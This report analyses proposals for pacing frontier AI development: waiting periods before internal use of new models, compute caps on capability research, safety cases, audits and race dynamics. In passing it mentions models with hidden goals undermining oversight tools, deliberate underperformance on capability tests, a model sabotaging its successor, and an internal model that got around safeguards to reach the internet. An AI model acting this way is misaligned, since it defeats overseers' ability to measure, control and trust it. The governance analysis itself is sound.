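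The last row matters most for enforcement. Anthropic's version forbids only one purpose, so someone has to decide what each piece of work is for. The rule from annawang is easier to check because it allows only one purpose. But it also keeps the new model from helping with safety research, where a more capable assistant might be valuable. That help might also be risky, because a model with hidden goals could weaken the tools that overseers use to catch it.

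### Why the delay is usually shorter than the wait

A 60-day waiting period delays the next model by less than 60 days, because the old model can still help with research during the wait. Suppose building the next model takes 120 units of research, and the company completes one unit a day with the old model's help and 1.5 with the new model's. Without a wait, the work takes 80 days. With the wait, the company completes 60 units in the first 60 days and the other 60 in the next 40, so the next model is finished 20 days later.

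Without a wait, the job takes $120 / 1.5 = 80$ days. With a 60-day wait, the company completes 60 units with the old model, then takes 40 days to complete the remaining 60 with the new one. The total is 100 days, which is 20 days longer than without the wait.

In general, if the wait is $W$ days and the company works at speed $s_{\text{old}}$ with the old model and $s_{\text{new}}$ with the new one,

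$$\text{delay} = W \left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

The better the new model is at research, the more a waiting period delays progress. A 60-day wait sets research back by less than three days if the model speeds up the work by 5%, and by 54 days if it makes the work ten times as fast. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of such rules, because they have the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that self-improvement will ever be rapid also have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to cause little delay.

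The formula holds only if the wait ends before the old model could have finished the job alone. In the example, the old model would take 120 days, so no wait can delay the next model by more than 40 days. The formula also assumes that each speed stays constant and that the old model can do any part of the work. If the old model can't do an essential step, the delay could be as long as the wait. The wait causes no delay if the company would have spent those 60 days on something that neither model can speed up, such as installing new chips.

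These delays add up over several generations. Suppose the company has just finished model 1, every later model takes another 120 units of research, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. The table shows the day the company would finish each model. The last column uses a delay of 270 days, close to the nine-month lag the AI Futures Project suggested in the summer.

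| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 120 |
| Model 3 | 133 | 143 | 173 | 240 |
| Model 4 | 169 | 183 | 227 | 330 |
| Model 5 | 193 | 211 | 264 | 403 |
| Model 6 | 208 | 232 | 296 | 457 |

By model 6, the 60-day wait has caused a total delay of 87 days. So a wait can delay a distant milestone by more than its own length, even though it adds less than that to each generation.

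The 60-day wait also lengthens the gap between models 5 and 6 from 16 days to 31, which gives overseers more time just when models are arriving fastest. But the company finishes model 6 while model 5 is still waiting, so testers have two models to examine at once. A waiting period sets a minimum time for each model but doesn't limit how many can be waiting. Unless the company hires more testers, each model could still get less than 60 days of their full attention.

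### The published estimates

Two groups have estimated how much Amodei's proposal would delay more advanced AI.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

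The later milestones are delayed more, as in the example with six models, because more generations have had to wait by then. Gould and Bostock say the delays aren't even longer because, as in the formula, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Lifland's 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he describes as generous. A real law would probably start later and exempt small improvements, and either would reduce the delay. His 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid acceleration, which an experiment doesn't guarantee. All his results are the middle values of very wide ranges.

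The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up, so a mistake in that model would affect both sets.

In one variant of the model, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a gain on some measure reflects a gain in real value. This judgment is hard to train because the outcome is difficult to measure and a model can game the measure. In this variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If the judgment instead improves as fast as AI's other research skills, the date moves to June 2027. The 20-month difference is several times as long as any delay in the table.

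If progress turns out slower, the waits will probably matter less, because each new model will be only a little more useful to researchers than the last. So the estimates are better for roughly comparing a 14-day wait with a 60-day one than for predicting a date.

Amodei's goal is to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland calls waiting periods promising but wants longer ones, and would rather pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China.

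A cap on the computing power used for capability research could add delay without a longer wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine such a cap with a lag. The cap would slow progress immediately, whereas the lag would have more effect later. They rate the cap alone as about as good as the lag alone or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds.

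### Is a 14-day wait worth having?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

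His calculation favors Anthropic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which he acknowledges is optimistic. If the old model continues the work at two-thirds of the new one's speed, as in the earlier example, six 14-day waits delay the last model by only 28 days, which is closer to the published estimates. He also suspects that six generations may be far too many.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but, on Häggström's reading, won't adopt it unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. Häggström also objects on moral grounds, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also describes the gap between the two figures as a sign of competitive and investor pressure.

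Amodei's answer is that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. This argument has some merit if research becomes extremely fast. With a 14-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next can have at most 26 links in a year, however quickly the models work, and with a 60-day wait it can have at most six. The limit of 26 has no effect at the pace of 2026, when a generation still takes months, but it would matter if a generation took a week.

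The wait also gives testers some time, though not much. Anthropic's 14-day wait contains ten working days, about half the minimum of 20 recommended for most evaluation methods and serious risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 60-day wait would be about twice that minimum. METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks. Testers can make up some of the shortfall by starting on earlier checkpoints, especially now that METR has staff working inside Anthropic.

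But more time helps only if someone uses it. Anthropic's pledge, as Häggström quotes it, doesn't require testers to finish anything in those 14 days, and it doesn't make the end of the wait depend on what they find. A model that worried its testers on day 13 could therefore be helping to design its successor on day 15. One variation annawang mentions would last until the developer meets some condition instead of for a fixed time. It might work best to combine the two, with a minimum number of days and a set of tests the model has to pass before it can start on research.

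A wait can also keep people involved in decisions they might otherwise hand over. Researchers who must use the old model for two weeks have to at least decide which tasks to save for the new one, and they have time to read what testers have learned about it. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The most convincing reply to Häggström is that the short wait gives Anthropic practice at enforcing a longer one. Lifland makes this point and also calls the likely delay "non-negligible". To enforce even a 14-day wait, Anthropic has to control which staff and agents can reach the new model, record what they use it for and settle arguments about what counts as capability research. Extending the wait to 60 days would then mostly mean changing a number. The experience would be much more useful to lawmakers and other companies if Anthropic published an account of it, including how often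 staff asked for exceptions and how often they broke the rule by accident.

Häggström is right that the delay is short. If the dangerous models are only a few generations away, a month adds very little time. The experiment makes more sense as preparation for a longer wait, and would achieve little if that wait never came.

### When the public gets the model first

A waiting period could still let a company sell the new model, so customers might have it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond, because outsiders could see what a model can do before it starts speeding up research at the company that built it.

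During its pause on general releases, Anthropic could use a new model for capability research after two weeks, while the public would wait much longer. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Anthropic is delaying all three to some extent, but only the delay to internal research has a fixed, short limit.

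If a developer releases a model before using it for its own research, other AI companies could buy access and use it for theirs. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish internal-only lags from uniform lags, which also restrict outside use. A uniform rule would stop rivals from taking advantage of the wait, but the developer would have to find out what its customers used the model for.

### Ways around a waiting period

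The easiest way to avoid the rule may be to improve models in small steps. Suppose regulators score capability on an index and count a model as "significantly" more capable if it scores at least ten points above the previous one. A developer could make five improvements of nine points each and gain 45 points without waiting. The rule from annawang prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second improvement would then be 18 points above the reference, and the whole family would have to wait. A fixed reference limits drift during retraining in the same way.

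A developer could also improve the system without changing the weights. If engineers give an approved model better tools and instructions, it may do far more research, even though the hash of its weights stays the same. elifland and romeo offer a second definition of a lag that could cover this. Under it, a company could use any AI no more capable than those it had trained X months ago, rather than only models that are X months old. Regulators would then have to test the model together with its tools.

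Any rule based on test scores gives developers a reason to keep scores low. The AI Futures Project expects that some might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research. It suggests fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to bring out abilities it hasn't shown, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that anyone trained the model to do badly. Both checks would need deep access to the company.

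The hardest disputes would be about what counts as capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) include any work that makes models even slightly more capable, including work that also makes them safer. This covers experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, and running models to help with any of this. But they admit that there is no crisp definition and that many cases are unclear.

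Suppose that during the wait, the new model fixes a bug in software that every research team uses. The safety team asked for the fix because the bug was spoiling safety experiments, but the fix also speeds up capability experiments. Anthropic could reasonably call this safety work, though it would count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and companies know much more about their own work than a regulator does.

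Even safety testing can produce useful research. To find out whether a model could speed up AI development, testers may ask it to make a training program run faster. If the model succeeds, the company has a faster training program. A strict rule would require testers to keep the results from the teams building the next model, at least until the waiting period ended.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. It also suggests allowing safety research only on a set share of a company's computing power, with the results published. A company that used that share for capability research would have to reveal its findings to its competitors.

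None of these definitions would help if a company did the forbidden work where auditors couldn't see it. An employee could copy the new model to computers outside the monitoring system and use it for capability research there, while the official records showed only safety tests. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about internal use, which doesn't mention computing power, needs independently checked records of what all of a company's computers are doing.

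## Limits on computing power for capability research

The records Lifland wants could also support a more direct rule. A *compute cap* limits the share or amount of computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. The company can still choose its methods and release dates, but its researchers can't run as many experiments.

### Why research speed depends on computing power

Researchers usually can't tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they have to train models with it and compare the results with those of the old method. As Tadepalli explains, progress requires both researchers to come up with ideas worth testing and computing power to find out which ones are good.

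In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt analyses Anthropic's acceleration using the formula $L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is research compute. Under this formula, if a cap cut research compute to a quarter while labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to $0.25^{0.45}$, or about 54%, of its earlier speed. A year's progress would then take about 22 months.

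Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible for computing power. The same cut would leave 66% of the speed at 0.3 and 38% at 0.7. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs rather than better software, so if the cap covered experiments but let training runs keep growing, overall progress would fall only to about 69% of its uncapped speed.

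Research labour is unlikely to stay fixed. A company could make up for losing three-quarters of its research compute if AI made its researchers about 3.1 times as productive. But AI agents that do research also need computing power. If they did all the research, and a quarter as many agents did a quarter as much work, a cap that also covered the agents would cut progress to 25% of its uncapped rate. A cap on experiments alone could therefore lose much of its effect as AI takes over research, while a cap that included the agents would have a larger effect.

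The formula's assumption that extra labour can always make up for missing computing power is also disputed. Some economists' formulas allow for a bottleneck, where additional researchers achieve almost nothing because they cannot test their ideas. If so, a cap would slow progress more. Greenblatt thinks his version is closer to the truth, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Other researchers take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. A cap would do less to prevent that, because each experiment would yield more and more progress.

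### A share or a fixed amount

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the computing power for experiments is the input that matters. Time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates, and under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of time horizons. If horizons had been doubling every six months, they would then double every year. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable, and that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity from the start.

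On the paper's assumptions, a government cap that limits capability research to a fixed percentage of a company's computing power would delay progress without permanently reducing its growth rate. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and spends 64 on capability research. A 16% cap cuts that to 16 units. If the company's total doubles every year, the capped amount is back to 64 units in two years and keeps doubling after that.

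A cap set as a fixed amount would keep restricting growth. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, as one option, capping AI research at 10% of the end-of-2026 level of compute spending, or even at zero. A fixed amount would slow progress much more over several years, so companies would have a stronger reason to evade it.

### The proposal to disclose and reallocate compute

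The most detailed plan for a cap, which Dean and Larsen published in November 2026, begins with what they call verified compute allocation disclosures.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its computers, including the type of chip and the hours used. For a research job, it also records who ran it, the code and data, and any agents or further jobs it started. These links matter because an agent could start an experiment while doing an apparently unrelated task.
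2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI models and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
3. **Publication.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share that went to each use, its method and the likely errors. It also describes about 30 of its other research projects, picked at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
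4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the published figures.

The random sample would be much more likely to include large projects than small ones. If a disguised capability project used 10% of the computing power in the sampled category, 30 picks would have about a 96% chance of including it. If it used 1%, the chance would be 26%, rising to 84% over six reports. Someone would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

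Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves.

Once the figures are reliable, a cap can move computing power to other uses. The plan illustrates this with a hypothetical company.

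| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, plus customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little capability, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, capability research keeps about 30% of its former computing power. Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would continue at about 58% of its earlier speed if labour didn't change. Customers would get 2.7 times as much computing power as before, so the company could earn revenue from most of what its researchers gave up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety research should instead use some of the customers' share.

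Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid self-improvement, by a year. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and much longer than the published estimates of the delay from a 60-day waiting period. But Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

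### Telling capability research from other work

Dean and Larsen define capability research broadly. They argue, however, that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from computing power outside the cap.

That condition is hard to meet under a strict cap. The earlier proposals from the AI Futures Project would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. In its projections, the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. This doubles the effective computing power for capability research, which by Greenblatt's formula makes software progress about 37% faster than intended. Under a 20% cap, the same additional 5% would make progress only about 11% faster.

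To address this, the group would make companies publish this work, as it also suggests for waiting periods. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, so little would be lost if all of it went to capability research. If the work turned out to be mostly about safety, the minimum could rise to 25%. But a company might keep its best methods out of published experiments, making those experiments less relevant to its most advanced models. Researchers could ask auditors for exceptions, but the auditors would then still have to judge what counts as capability research.

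Work for customers can also contribute to capability research. A company could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen instead count customer traffic as capability research if the company later trains on it.

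Privacy agreements make these limits harder to check. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, so the company's records would show how much text the model processed but not the text itself. A company could hide research by running it through such an account. An auditor might notice that the customer was unusually large or had ties to the company, but would have no transcripts to confirm the suspicion.

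### Verifying a speed limit

According to Lifland, an auditor must check that the computers it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others. Almost any speed limit, including a waiting period, requires the second check.

Lifland also argues for checking experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delays only training runs, new methods pile up unused, which he calls a "software overhang". The same may happen during Anthropic's delay. Rivals could steal the unused methods before the next run begins. A compute cap reduces this problem because it also slows the discovery of new methods.

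AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those are capability research. This would catch a large training run quickly, but a company could split some experiments into many small jobs. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's logs would help an auditor work out which ones belong to the same experiment.

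The kinds of cheating that most worry Dean and Larsen are companies using outside computers and mislabelling capability research. Both could happen without an outright lie. A manager with a deadline could decide that a borderline project was really safety work, and hundreds of such decisions would make the published figures wrong. Leaders might also not know what their staff were doing.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure of a real cap. They claim that with additional checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of six percentage points would let a company with a 15% cap use 21%, making software progress about 16% faster by Greenblatt's formula. With a 5% cap, the company could use 11% and go about 43% faster. Such an audit would work reasonably well for a moderate cap but poorly for a very strict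 one.

The 6% figure is a prediction about a system that companies have yet to adopt. Anthropic has taken a first step by publishing a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. But a company that volunteers this information when no cap applies has little reason to hide anything, so a successful check wouldn't show that an audit could catch a company that was hiding something.

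### What a tenfold cut might do

A simulation based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress estimates that a much deeper cut, to a tenth of the computing power for research and training, would make the period of rapid self-improvement last about six times as long. The 80% range is 3.5 to eight times.

By Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold cut to experiments with labour fixed would make software progress only 2.8 times slower. The simulation also cuts the computing power for AI researchers and final training runs, which explains some of the difference. It treats AI progress as one training run that never stops. Let $E$ be the total training a model has received, adjusted for the efficiency of the software, $T$ the speed of the training hardware and $S$ the current efficiency of the software. Capability then grows at the rate

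$$g = \frac{T \times S}{E}.$$

Cutting $T$ to a tenth immediately cuts $g$ to a tenth. But the company keeps the model it already has, and $S$ continues to rise as researchers find better methods. Growth therefore partly recovers, and the whole period takes six times as long instead of ten.

The slowdown would be closer to fivefold if the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, because human researchers would still be doing more of the work. The simulation compares the cut with a world where computing power stops growing at the same moment. Without a cap, companies would keep adding chips, so a permanent tenfold cut could cause a longer delay than the sixfold estimate implies. The simulation also leaves out the extra resources needed to train some models from scratch, so it probably underestimates the slowdown.

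The sixfold estimate is consistent with Dean and Larsen's one-year delay. Their cap is milder and begins earlier, and the delay from a sixfold slowdown depends on how long self-improvement would take at full speed. The slowdown would add 30 months to a six-month process but only ten months to a two-month one.

### Caps, waiting periods and safety cases

A third approach would block a model until its developer has made an acceptable *safety case*, a structured argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Westover describes a common version, in which independent auditors review the argument and the company has to stop development if they find it unconvincing.

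| | Compute cap | Waiting period | Safety-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Computing power for capability research | Use of a new model to help build the next | Deployment, and further development if the case fails |
| When it slows progress | Immediately | Mostly later, when new models speed up research more | When auditors reject a case |
| What auditors must establish | What all the computers are doing | Which models are doing capability research | Whether the model is safe enough |
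| Main weakness | Hidden or mislabelled research | Little effect at first | No reliable way to judge dangerous models |

Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, compared caps and waiting periods. They would ideally use both, but would settle for one if it proved much more feasible. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, whose model also produced most of the estimates for these measures, so an outside group's estimate would be valuable.

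Lifland and Dean report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than reallocate computing power. He mostly has in mind a system under which a company couldn't use a model internally if a risk assessment found the risk too high. The caps and waiting periods that Lifland and Dean compare would apply whatever an assessment found, so their disagreement with Hubinger is partly about how far to trust risk assessments. Lifland has a similar disagreement with Amodei, who favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

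A good argument for tying restrictions to risk is that a fixed cap on computing power can cause most of its delay in the early, less dangerous stage of automated research. If that stage would take twelve months at full speed and the later stage three, a cap that halves the speed of both adds twelve months to the first but only three to the second. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness. Extra time is more valuable in the later stage, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A rule based on risk could allow faster progress early and impose most of the delay later.

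A safety-case rule could also make a company withdraw a model that tried to sabotage its successor until the company had dealt with the problem. A compute cap would let the company keep using the model as long as the company stayed within its share. The AI Futures Project therefore regarded a limit on assessed risk as the ideal system in the summer of 2026, if governments could make it work. It gave the example of limiting each company to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies at that limit for a year would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe, if the risks were independent.

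Westover thinks such a system would fail now. He argues that even if a "magic box" could perfectly predict whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, a company might still develop dangerous methods that a foreign government could steal and use. Waiting until the first dangerous model appears is also risky, because slowing down may take longer than expected. And a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals, whereas they can see the sacrifice involved in cutting research now.

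No such box exists. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them for approval. He expects companies to continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The rule might also discourage companies from running tests where a model could misbehave, since a bad result would weaken their case.

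Compute caps require judgment, as safety cases do, but mistakes would usually do less damage. An auditor who misclassifies a research project lets the company make somewhat more progress than the rule intended, whereas one who wrongly accepts a safety case may let it deploy a catastrophic model. A government could also use its discretion over safety cases to favour one company. Unequal treatment would be easier to spot if the same percentage cap applied to everyone. For now, a cap looks like the more dependable way to slow progress, with further restrictions when risk assessments find a specific danger.

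### Adjustable caps and taxes

Any fixed cap may turn out to be too loose or too strict. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when slowing down would be most useful, so governments need controls they can adjust. One option is a cap that rises over time at a rate regulators can change. Another is a variable-rate tax on capability research.

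A progressive tax would charge a higher rate as capability research took up a larger share of a company's spending on computing power. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on computing power, 40% of it for capability research. Research spending up to 15% of the total is untaxed, the next 15% is taxed at 50%, and anything above that is taxed at 200%. The company would owe $0.75 billion on the middle portion and $2 billion on the last, which would give it a strong reason to cut back. But a company that expected to dominate the market might pay the tax and continue. Regulators also couldn't know in advance how much computing power companies would use for research under a tax, whereas a cap sets the limit directly.

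IFP, a think tank, would apply the restriction only after a company's automated research crossed a risk threshold. Analysts would first identify the activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to uses such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids slowing progress before there is a reason to, but regulators would have to notice that a company had crossed a threshold quickly enough to act.

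Adjustments to the limits should also depend on how fast models are improving. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes limits on inputs, such as computing power, from limits on the speed of progress, and thinks input limits look fairly easy to game. Even an honest company could find a method that needs half as much computing power and so move faster under the same cap. The AI Futures Project proposes that regulators test companies' internal models and tighten the compute limits if capabilities rise too quickly. This would give companies a reason to keep their test scores low, as waiting periods would.

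## What slowing down costs, and whether rivals will slow too

Slowing AI development has downsides, some for the company that slows down and others for people who had no part in the decision.

### Who bears the costs

Slowing down would make some people wait for the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a limit delayed new cures by a year, patients who couldn't wait that long would go without them. A compute cap would leave companies with more computing power to serve customers, so people could get more use out of existing models and would miss only what better ones could have added.

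A company that slows down loses sales and part of its lead, which hurts its shareholders and staff. Anthropic paused general releases and delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman says the shift towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it.

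Investors didn't seem alarmed by the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the company had gone public only 11 days earlier and other news could have moved the price.

Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A $10 million audit would hardly matter to a large developer but could ruin a startup. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of protection. InfoQ quotes him as saying that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with $10^{25}$ operations, about 1% of what a frontier model now uses. He says the draft also counts later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapted an open model of that size might need risk assessments,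 independent audits and embedded evaluators.

Amodei says he supports rules that apply only or mostly to frontier companies. If Sacks describes the draft correctly, it doesn't fit that aim, but Congress could raise the threshold to $10^{26}$, which California and New York already use. Even with a higher threshold, holding every company to the same speed would keep the leader ahead. If the cap is a share of each company's computing power, a company with ten times the computers can still do ten times the research. This would hurt startups, and also customers, who would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

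A limit harms users when it delays a safer model. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, resisted prompt injection better than Argon did, so delaying Carbon by three months would have left Argon's users more exposed for that long. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI. An exemption for security work, like the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait, would reduce this harm.

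Going fast has drawbacks too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and be no slower overall. This is plausible for a delay of a few weeks, but hardly plausible for a rule meant to add a year.

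### Why each company may race

Suppose two companies face the same choice between keeping to a speed limit and racing. The table shows the payoff to one of them on an invented scale, where higher is better.

| | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept to the limit. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

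A binding rule with a penalty of 2 changes the payoffs so that keeping to the limit has the higher payoff in both columns. Each company can then slow down without having to trust the other. The penalty would have to be above 1 if auditors caught every violation, and above 4 if they caught only a quarter. It therefore needs to be larger when it is harder to check how companies use their computers.

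Companies could try to agree on such a rule themselves, but agreeing with competitors to hold back products might break competition law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate. Even with a waiver, they would have to settle the terms, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

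Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, is fairly pessimistic overall but thinks domestic regulation has a better chance of solving this problem than anything available between countries. Governments exist partly to resolve conflicts in which everyone would gain from a common rule but nobody will go first. The game also assumes that both companies take the danger seriously. If a company's leaders think the risk is negligible, they may see no benefit in a common limit, and only the penalty would restrain them.

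### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. This gap illustrates the problem with slowing down alone, since Anthropic could fall behind if only it kept to the longer wait. It had a similar reason in June for not pausing alone. According to Quartz (2026), it thought a pause by one company would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

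Amodei hopes that good practice will spread by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a new employee chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

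There is some evidence that he is right. Constantin reports that on September 12, the day Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would match it. But giving evaluators access barely reduces a company's lead. Rivals have less reason to copy a long waiting period, because it reduces a company's lead more and the company may lose ground if others don't wait.

OpenAI's response in November fits this pattern. Hours after Amodei published his essay proposing a limit on the rate of AI progress, OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders focus on how much smarter than people it should become.

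The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race when it races towards superintelligence to set an example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first.

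According to InfoQ, Amodei argues that setting an example is not enough and that the requirements must eventually become law, because one careless company could endanger the public even if most others were careful.

Companies that agreed to a common limit would also have to agree on how to measure it. Pachocki has suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). InfoQ reports that on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and later models below 0.8. Companies could promise not to go below an agreed score until their monitoring and security reached stated milestones. But perplexity mainly tracks progress in pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still make large gains through reinforcement learning or better tools.

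### Who should pay for more safety research

A company can do more safety research without slowing down if it takes the computing power from its customers instead of its capability researchers. It would lose revenue but keep its lead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to compare these two options.

The model follows one company through an 18-month *takeoff*, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, the company spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The danger at any moment is

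$$\lambda = \left(h + k\,\dot{F}\right)e^{-S}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the monthly rate at which the company risks permanently losing control of AI, $h$ is the danger of running a model at its current capability for a month, $\dot{F}$ is how fast capability rises, and $k$ is the danger added by each unit of new capability. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. If $H$ is the total of $\lambda$ over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

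Taking computing power from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. It also leaves the company running dangerous models for longer and delays the benefits of better ones. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research would delay the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. Taking the computing power from customers instead would cause no delay, but customers would get less service in the meantime.

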